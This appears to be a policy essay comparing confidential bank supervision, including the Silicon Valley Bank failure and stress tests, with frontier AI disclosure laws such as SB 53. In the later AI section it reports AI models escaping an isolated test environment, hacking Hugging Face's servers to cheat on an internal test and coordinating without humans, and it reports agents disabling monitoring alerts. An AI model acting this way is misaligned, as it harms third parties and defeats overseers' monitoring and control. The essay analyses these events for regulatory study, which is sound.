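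Dedicated continuous supervision suits an industry in which a few complicated companies can deteriorate quickly and would do great damage if they failed. Some researchers would extend it to AI developers. Supervisors can ask questions a company does not expect, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed reporting form. A team that follows one company for years is also more likely to notice anything odd. However, the model is expensive, and even 20 examiners depend heavily on summaries that the bank prepares.

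Examiners grade every bank on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known as CAMELS. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back, and market risk includes changes in interest rates. Each part gets a grade from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), and examiners also set an overall grade, which is not a simple average of the six. A poor grade can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and block a merger.

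When examiners find a weakness, they usually send the bank a private demand known as a "matter requiring attention". The Fed has a more urgent version for serious problems. If the bank does not do enough, examiners can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that is also normally private, or issue a formal order, which is usually public.

### Why the findings stay secret

Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, grades, letters between the bank and its examiners, and the agency's internal memos. It belongs to the agency, even when the bank has a copy. The bank may show it to its own directors and staff, but has traditionally needed permission to show it to most other people. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for bank examination records, so someone who requests them cannot get them by showing that their release would not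 harm the bank commercially.

A bank may not publish even a good grade from its examiners, because depositors would then suspect that any bank that stayed silent had received a bad one. A listed bank must still tell investors about a material loss, but it may not add that examiners had criticised how it managed the risk.

One argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour, and the nuclear industry defends its private reactor grades the same way. Examiners learn much from informal conversations, such as by asking a manager why a large loan seemed safe. But bankers already have a reason to be guarded with an examiner who can lower their grade, and they must hand over their records anyway. Candour is a better reason to keep conversations private than to hide the agency's final decisions.

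Secrecy may also prevent bank runs. Suppose a bank owes $100 million to uninsured depositors. It has $10 million in cash, plus bonds that will pay $95 million when they mature but would sell for only $80 million today. The bank can repay everyone if the depositors wait, but if they all withdraw today, it can raise only $90 million and the last in line will lose money. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw has reason to do so first. A published grade of 4 could start a run and destroy a bank that would otherwise have repaid everyone.

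This danger is real, but it is smaller when a bank's depositors are mostly insured or when bad news comes out regularly in small amounts. Secrecy also exposes depositors to risk, because they may keep putting money into a bank that its examiners already distrust.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money.

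On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. By comparison, when Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days.

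Fed staff who had not supervised SVB then reviewed their colleagues' work. In its *Preface* (2023) to the review, the Federal Reserve says it decided to release many normally confidential documents because of the exceptional circumstances. The documents show that SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

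| Date | What examiners did or learned | SVB's grades afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Completed the 2020 examination | Liquidity 1, management 2, overall 2 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how SVB planned for withdrawals | Unchanged |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | Unchanged |
| August 2022 | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 | Liquidity 2, management 3, overall 3 |
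| November 2022 | Found SVB's interest-rate models unreliable and planned another downgrade | Unchanged |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials that clients had moved out a net $49 billion that year | Unchanged |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting a memorandum of understanding when SVB failed | Unchanged |

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) still had a "satisfactory" liquidity grade when it failed in a run. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* recounts that in January 2023, Fed supervisors noted that the grade could go up or down depending on withdrawals. Examiners had also seen problems with SVB's handling of interest-rate risk in their 2020 and 2021 examinations, but had raised them only as advice. SVB had repeatedly broken its own limits on this risk since 2017.

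In autumn 2021 the team considered a much lower grade for the holding company's governance but decided it did not yet have enough support, partly because a previous team had graded SVB satisfactory only months earlier. Staff told the reviewers that since about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. Ratings and enforcement also needed agreement between the regional Reserve Bank in San Francisco and the Fed's Board in Washington, and the memorandum of understanding took more than seven months to draft.

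The Fed had also cut its scheduled supervision hours for SVB by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. A larger team took over in 2021, but by then SVB had outgrown the earlier arrangements.

The Federal Reserve Board in Washington also graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision every year. Its 2022 assessment praised the SVB team and rated the large-bank programme "strong", according to the Federal Reserve. The assessment was as confidential as the supervision itself, and the officials who carried it out had also taken part in decisions about SVB.

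In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness blamed poor priorities, saying that examiners issued many demands without ranking them or aiming them at the risks that later caused the bank to fail. The more usual criticism is that examiners knew enough but were too timid. The examiners' 31 findings partly support the witness. About half concerned technology, data or outside suppliers, and only one was specifically about interest-rate risk. But six concerned liquidity and three the people and systems that should have controlled every risk, so examiners had not missed the main problems entirely.

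Investors could not see any of these findings or grades, but they could see some of the underlying trouble. SVB's accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against about $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Its share price fell by roughly two-thirds that year, yet most large depositors stayed until March 2023.

If the Fed had published the August 2022 downgrade, the run might have come seven months earlier, or SVB's managers might have raised capital while its shares were still worth much more. The case therefore doesn't prove that publication would have saved the bank. It is stronger evidence that secrecy protected the examiners from pressure, because no depositor, journalist or member of Congress could ask why a bank with so many open findings still had good grades.

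One failure is also weak evidence of how supervision usually works. The Fed gives extra attention to the largest banks in each of its 12 districts, so a bank in a district with few large banks can get more attention than an equally large bank in a district with bigger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares such banks. Those that got more attention had less risky loans and more stable earnings, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that supervision can make banks safer, but it cannot show whether secrecy helps, because both groups of banks had confidential examiners.

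### When regulators publish the results

Bank stress tests are a partial exception to the secrecy. Regulators imagine a severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose, and check whether it would have enough capital left.

In spring 2009, investors did not know which large US banks could survive the financial crisis. The Fed and the other agencies tested the 19 largest bank groups and published the results for each one on 7 May. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion. Most of the money came from private investors, and confidence in the banks recovered.

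Publication did not cause a run, but the government had promised to supply capital to any tested bank that could not raise it. Other emergency programmes were running at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the published figures. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, used share prices and found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much.

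Europe's test the following year went much worse. Regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010 and announced that only seven had failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By the end of November, Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Publishing test results may do more harm than publishing nothing if few investors believe them and no money is available to support weak banks.

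Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra analyse the costs of disclosure in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014). They think publication can make banks more stable, but they identify several ways it could backfire:

- Banks may stop sharing risks. Suppose one of ten banks will lose $10 billion, and nobody knows which. All ten might agree in advance to pay $1 billion each. If a test names the loser first, the other nine will refuse.
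- Managers may choose investments that do well in the test instead of investments that are good for the bank.
- Depositors and investors may overreact to a published result because each expects the others to react to it.
- Traders may do less research of their own, which would make share prices less useful to regulators as a warning.

Later evidence eases the last worry somewhat. The Fed now regularly publishes stress test results for individual large banks. In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that prices and trading moved more than usual when results came out, so investors were learning something from them. They found no sign that stock analysts had cut back their own work. But these tests mostly took place in calm years, so the study is weaker evidence of what publication would do in a panic.

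A published test also reveals only the risks it includes. SVB was due to take its first Fed stress test in 2024. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall, so investors would have learned little about SVB's main weakness from a pass in either year. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its test models and ask for public comment on its scenarios. Outsiders could then spot such a gap, but banks could also use the models to choose assets whose risks the test understates.

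In 1989, Congress required regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders, which allowed something closer to a direct test of secrecy. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders from before and after the change. Regulators issued more orders and acted sooner after the change, particularly in counties where more people read newspapers. The orders also became longer and more complex, and used more standard wording.

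Congress passed the 1989 law after hundreds of savings institutions had failed, and the law also strengthened regulators' powers, so regulators might have become tougher even without publication. The difference between counties makes it more likely that publicity mattered, because the legal powers were the same everywhere. But Kleymenova and Tomy also found that regulators relied more on signals that the public could observe. This may be a drawback of publication, because examiners are useful mainly for seeing what outsiders cannot, and they would lose that advantage if they acted only when they could easily defend their decisions in public.

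The evidence supports treating examinations and enforcement decisions differently. Examiners probably need privacy while they question a bank and work out what is wrong. Publishing enforcement decisions seems to make agencies act sooner, and the 1989 change did not end confidential examination. Publishing every grade immediately would be a much bigger step, and there is no good evidence about its effects.

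### Capture

A regulator that spends years inside a company may start to serve the company's interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. Capture can be material, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank in the hope of a well-paid job there. It can also be cultural, when examiners spend so much time with intelligent and confident bankers that they come to see problems as the bankers do. Secrecy makes both kinds harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare the examiner's decision with the evidence.

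After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to banks, were afraid to contradict their superiors, and sought consensus so persistently that strong criticisms became weaker as more people reviewed them. The report was itself confidential until a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

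The Segarra recordings suggest that some of these habits persisted. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one case, her colleagues had doubts about a deal that would help the Spanish bank Santander appear to have more capital. One senior official called it "legal but shady", but the examiners raised the matter with Goldman only gently.

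The New York Fed dismissed Segarra in May 2012. She said it was for refusing to withdraw her conclusion that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and cited poor performance. Courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. The recordings cover one team at one bank over a few months, and Segarra chose what to record, but they are unusual evidence because outsiders almost never hear examiners discuss a bank.

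In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the grades that federal and state examiners gave to state-chartered banks they took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did, and states often raised grades again on their turn. Since banks did not choose the timing, differences between banks cannot explain the gap.

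The leniency seems to have done harm. States with the largest gaps had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government aid they received in the crisis. But the study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks. A better explanation was that state regulators worried more about the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources.

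In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied the career histories of people who had worked for bank regulators. More examiners left for banks when enforcement was strong, the opposite of what we would expect if banks mainly rewarded lenient examiners with jobs. Banks may have wanted people who understood the rules that were causing them trouble. That would give examiners a different bad incentive, to favour complicated rules that make their own expertise more valuable.

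These patterns do not rule out individual misconduct. Keeping information secret makes it more valuable to anyone who can obtain it. In 2016 Goldman agreed to pay the Fed $36.3 million over its employees' use of confidential supervisory information, some of which a former New York Fed examiner had brought to the bank.

### Who can check the examiners?

Moving examiners between banks is a simple remedy for cultural capture, and the NRC also moves its resident inspectors between reactors, though a new team has to learn a complicated company from the beginning. The examiners who took over at SVB in 2021 saw problems that the earlier team had missed or tolerated, but they hesitated to overrule the grade that team had recently given. Rotation would work better if new examiners could change a grade without having to show that their predecessors were wrong.

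Overlapping agencies can also catch each other's mistakes, but they do this better when they judge a bank separately than when they must agree before either can act. In the alternating examinations, a strict federal examiner could correct a lenient state one. By contrast, the Fed and California's regulator supervised SVB together and signed the same letter about its grades. The draft memorandum of understanding was on its way back to California for another review when the bank failed.

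Inspectors general investigate their own agencies with some independence from management. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended that supervisors of large banks consider future risks as well as current financial figures. Such reviews can be frank and detailed, but an inspector general usually writes them after a bank has failed and cost the insurance fund money. Regularly reviewing a random sample of banks, including healthy ones, would be more useful because it could find slow supervision before a failure.

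The quality of an independent review depends on who conducts it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision since 2025, thinks the 2023 review was rushed and too narrow. In March 2026 she announced that the Fed had hired outsiders to do another, according to *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that the passage of time now allows an objective look at the events.

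In June, senators alleged that the firm the Fed had hired had a conflict of interest. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they noted that Randal Quarles had chaired a recent report from the firm. Quarles had led supervision at the Fed when the Fed loosened the rules that the 2023 review criticised. In July, a second letter on the committee's website asked the Fed's inspector general whether the new review was a waste of money.

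If agencies published examination records after a delay, outside researchers could compare what examiners said about hundreds of banks with what later happened to them, including the banks that survived. At present, researchers can mostly read only about failures. Old records can still be sensitive, however. One of SVB's findings, from June 2019, was still open at the time of the run almost four years later. An agency could start the delay when a bank has fixed the problem, and limit the total period of secrecy to perhaps five or ten years so that unresolved findings are eventually published. It could publish statistics much sooner, such as how many findings are open and how long banks take to resolve them.

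### Fewer demands on banks since 2025

In late 2025, the Fed told its supervisors to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation that do not threaten a bank's safety (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision*, 2025). It expanded the instructions in April 2026 and updated them in September. Bowman said the aim was to sharpen supervision without narrowing it.

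The OCC and the FDIC went further on 27 August 2026 by issuing a binding rule, which took effect on 2 November. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) sets out its three levels:

| What examiners can issue | What they must find | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal enforcement for an unsafe practice | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm, or already has | Obey the order |
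| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or already has; or a violation of banking law | Correct the problem and report to its board |
| Supervisory observation | A lesser weakness | Nothing |

Examiners cannot turn an observation into a formal demand just because the bank ignored it, but they can take that into account when they grade the bank.

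Supporters told the OCC and FDIC that too many demands concerned non-financial matters and that bank staff spent more and more time answering them. Opponents replied that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies reject that claim as inconsistent with their experience and cite Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

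SVB is an awkward example for supporters of the new rule. A narrower focus might well have led examiners to spend more time on SVB's bonds and less on its passwords. But when examiners issued the six liquidity findings in November 2021, SVB was still growing fast and interest rates were near zero, so its managers could have argued that nobody could reasonably expect material harm. The Fed's reviewers also concluded that waiting for more evidence was one of the main causes of delay, and the new rule requires more evidence from examiners. Even under the new rule, examiners could have issued a demand in 2022, because SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which violated a Fed regulation.

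In May 2026 regulators also proposed changing the CAMELS grades to give more weight to a bank's current finances and less to its management, according to California's bank regulator, which examined SVB and opposes the plan (Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026)). Banks want tighter limits on downgrades and perhaps no management grade (Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*). Yet SVB's management grade fell below satisfactory in August 2022, while its grades for capital, earnings and liquidity never did.

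Fed enforcement had already declined before these changes, with the number of actions dropping sharply in 2020 and continuing to fall under presidents of both parties. Conversable Economist's *Is the Fed Taking It Too Easy on Bank Enforcement* (2026) suggests that banks may have become safer or supervisors less watchful. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the grades and private demands that would help them judge are confidential. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to drop the new limits, arguing that the limits could stop examiners from keeping up with risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

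The secrecy rules may loosen too, but mostly for the benefit of banks and their business partners. In summer 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information with more people without asking first. Under the FDIC's version, these would include outside lawyers, technology suppliers and possible merger partners, who would have to sign confidentiality agreements. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), the OCC admitted that treating all such information alike limits government accountability.

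The FDIC's proposal would end most restrictions after 25 years, which is its main change for the public. If the same limit had applied to the August 2022 letter downgrading SVB, and the bank had survived, researchers could have read the letter from 2047.

Agencies that collect secrets also have to protect them. In 2025 the OCC revealed that hackers had read its officials' emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. In July 2026 regulators said they would send and store less of the most sensitive material, for example by reading it at the bank (Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They also promised to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromised the banks' data. Nobody can enforce that promise, as Pape (2026) points out in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, whereas banks must report their own serious breaches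 within 36 hours.

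## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and how did the rules fare in their first serious incident?

Frontier AI developers now have duties similar to some of those in the older regimes. The largest must publish safety documents, as listed companies publish accounts, and give an agency other information in confidence, as banks do with their examiners. They must also report certain incidents by a deadline, as reactor operators do. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into another company's computers, and California concluded that its new law did not require a report.

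### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer has to publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

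A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model behaving in particular ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

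| Law | Who is covered | What is published | What goes only to government | Incident deadline | Redactions | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Chosen by the developer, which must explain them | None required | $1 million per violation |
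| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same documents as California | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Same as California | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's law (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | Same thresholds as California | Framework, model reports and an audit report | Incident reports | Same as New York | Developer redacts the audit report | Independent audit every year | Same as New York |
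| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (since August 2025; fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties generally above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training data and, where needed, of safety documents | Full framework, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Developer can leave sensitive details out of public summaries | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the EU's AI Office can test models | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

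SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but it does not set a level of safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. If a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can seek a penalty. The company could instead weaken the promise first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

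New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, follows California's closely, but small differences in wording could matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's 72-hour period also begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, as a listed company can after a cyberattack.

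A new office in New York's financial regulator will receive the reports. It can write further rules, including ones that require more reporting, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

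Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety, check whether the developer has substantially complied and explain each failure (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send the report to the state. Because the developer will hire its own auditor, the auditor will have some of the same reasons to be lenient that Arthur Andersen had at Enron. The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028, a year after the disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower protections take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

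The European Union relies more on supervision. Developers can comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they send their full safety documents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish only summaries, and only when these help assess or reduce a risk. The AI Office can also demand more documents and test a model itself. SB 53 gives neither power to California's Office of Emergency Services, the disaster agency that receives reports under the law.

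The penalties also differ greatly. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

### Secrets and vague promises

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. No official reviews the redactions before publication. When Europe's drug regulator reviewed companies' proposed commercial redactions, it accepted only about a quarter, so some AI developers will probably redact more than they need to.

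A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators changed this to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee.

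The published frameworks may also be too vague to be useful. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. The scores did not measure compliance with SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. A framework could score badly and still comply, because the law mostly requires a company to describe whatever approach it has chosen.

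John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) agree in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials verify the companies' claims. So far California has done less about verification than about disclosure. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and Singer and colleagues say the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

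### The Hugging Face hack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its AI had left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Two models took part, and they were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

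In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had exchanged messages and worked together without human involvement. Later that month, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security. OpenAI says it has since published detailed technical reports on the July incident, both its own and independent ones.

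The public learned a lot from these disclosures, but they are weak evidence that companies will volunteer the truth next time. Another company had been attacked and could have announced the hack itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. If the models had escaped from the test environment but reached only OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have known to ask about it.

### Why California's law did not require a report

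The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
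- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

OpenAI did lose control of its models, but no death or injury has come to light, which rules out the first and third categories. The second depends on the scale of the harm. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but only where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On the natural reading, an attack that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would not qualify. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

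Only the fourth category could cover a near miss, and it is less obvious whether it applies here. The models got around one of OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests would not apply if the test was meant to measure something other than deception. But a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, and the law does not define a "materially increased" risk. The state read the law reasonably, though a stricter official might have reached a different conclusion.

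A later event may have come closer to meeting the definition of a critical safety incident. In early October OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone recounts. Whether this qualified would again depend on whether it involved deception and how much risk increased. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but it must be anonymised.

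New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have helped, because its law uses the same four categories of incident and the deadline applies only to events that fit one of them.

California's threshold was lower in earlier drafts. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents by limiting some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which covers the theft of a model's weights even if it damages only property.

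An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would probably have covered the hack. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A model acting by itself in a way no user requested could have been such an incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom made a mistake.

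### The same hack under older rules

The other regimes would have treated the same facts very differently:

| Trigger | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | – | – |
| Investor materiality | Only if it were a listed company and judged the hack material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that judgement |
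| A list of events like the NRC's | Yes, if the list included failed barriers | The regulator, and later the public | Hours by telephone, 60 days in writing |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the breach was serious enough | The AI Office, in confidence | Five days after learning of the model's role |

OpenAI is private, so it had no duty to disclose the incident to stock market investors. If it had been listed and worth $900 billion, a direct cost of $1 billion would have been about 0.1 percent of its value. Lawsuits, lost customers and delays to new models could have cost it much more, so managers could have argued for or against a filing.

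If both companies had been listed, Hugging Face, the victim, might have had to tell investors about the hack under the investor's test, while OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it did not need to. Hugging Face is much smaller than OpenAI, and other developers trust it with their files, so a break-in could do more damage to its business in proportion to its size.

A nuclear operator does not make this calculation. It must telephone the NRC within eight hours of finding a safety barrier seriously degraded, even if no radiation has escaped. A test environment meant to contain a dangerous model is a similar barrier. Under an equivalent rule, OpenAI would have had to report the escape even if the models had never reached Hugging Face.

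The written report might have been more useful than the telephone call. Within 60 days, OpenAI would have had to explain the cause, describe similar past events and say how it would prevent another. Other developers could then have checked their own test environments. OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, so the others presumably had something to learn. After the 1977 mishap at Davis-Besse, no such warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

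Even with a list of reportable events, a company can report only those it notices, and a developer that does not monitor its tests may never discover that a model escaped.

The European code seems to come closer than the other AI rules to covering the hack. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lists cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. But the underlying law defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not qualify. It could also have questioned whether the code covered models still in testing.

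### How many reports are too many?

Supporters of a narrow threshold worry that an agency would receive more trivial reports than it could handle. Developers try to make models misbehave in tests, and agents sometimes exceed their instructions in harmless ways. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day, and the agent tried to get around a restriction in 1 of every 10,000, reporting each attempt would produce about 3,650 reports a year. The operators of all US power reactors filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC has specialists to sort through them.

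A disclosure duty that is too broad could also make companies look less carefully for problems. If every problem they found meant another report, and perhaps a lawsuit, developers might run fewer tests or keep poorer records.

These are good reasons to leave out minor misbehaviour in tests, but they do not justify waiting for an injury. A successful break-in at another company is a clear event, and presumably still a rare one. Including it in SB 53's definition would have required OpenAI to file only one report in July. The same applies to a model that escapes from a test environment meant to isolate it. Singer and colleagues expect incidents like the July hack to become more frequent and more serious, and want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about them.

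If they are right, the number of reports could still rise quickly. An agency would then need staff to sort the reports. Illinois can pay for that staff more easily because it can charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the hack, and by early October the state had subpoenaed OpenAI about the cybersecurity risks of its agents (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*). A subpoena can force a company to hand over information that no disclosure law requires, but officials have to know enough to ask for it. In this case, they learned enough from OpenAI's own announcement.

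On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and so created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. California's local governments have used it against makers of lead paint. Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and says the company's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit does not depend on whether OpenAI should have filed an incident report.

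Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. Those profits could far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The court has not yet decided whether any of the claims are right.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had strengthened its safeguards since the hack and created a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

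Other labs have the same problem, which does not refute the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate but does suggest that a lawsuit against one company is a poor substitute for rules that apply to all of them. A suit may also take years, and the models in question will be obsolete by then.

The lawsuit could make developers less open. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring and a research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings. A duty to report would give companies less choice about whether to disclose them. SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not generally require developers to publish everything they learn about such risk.

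### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

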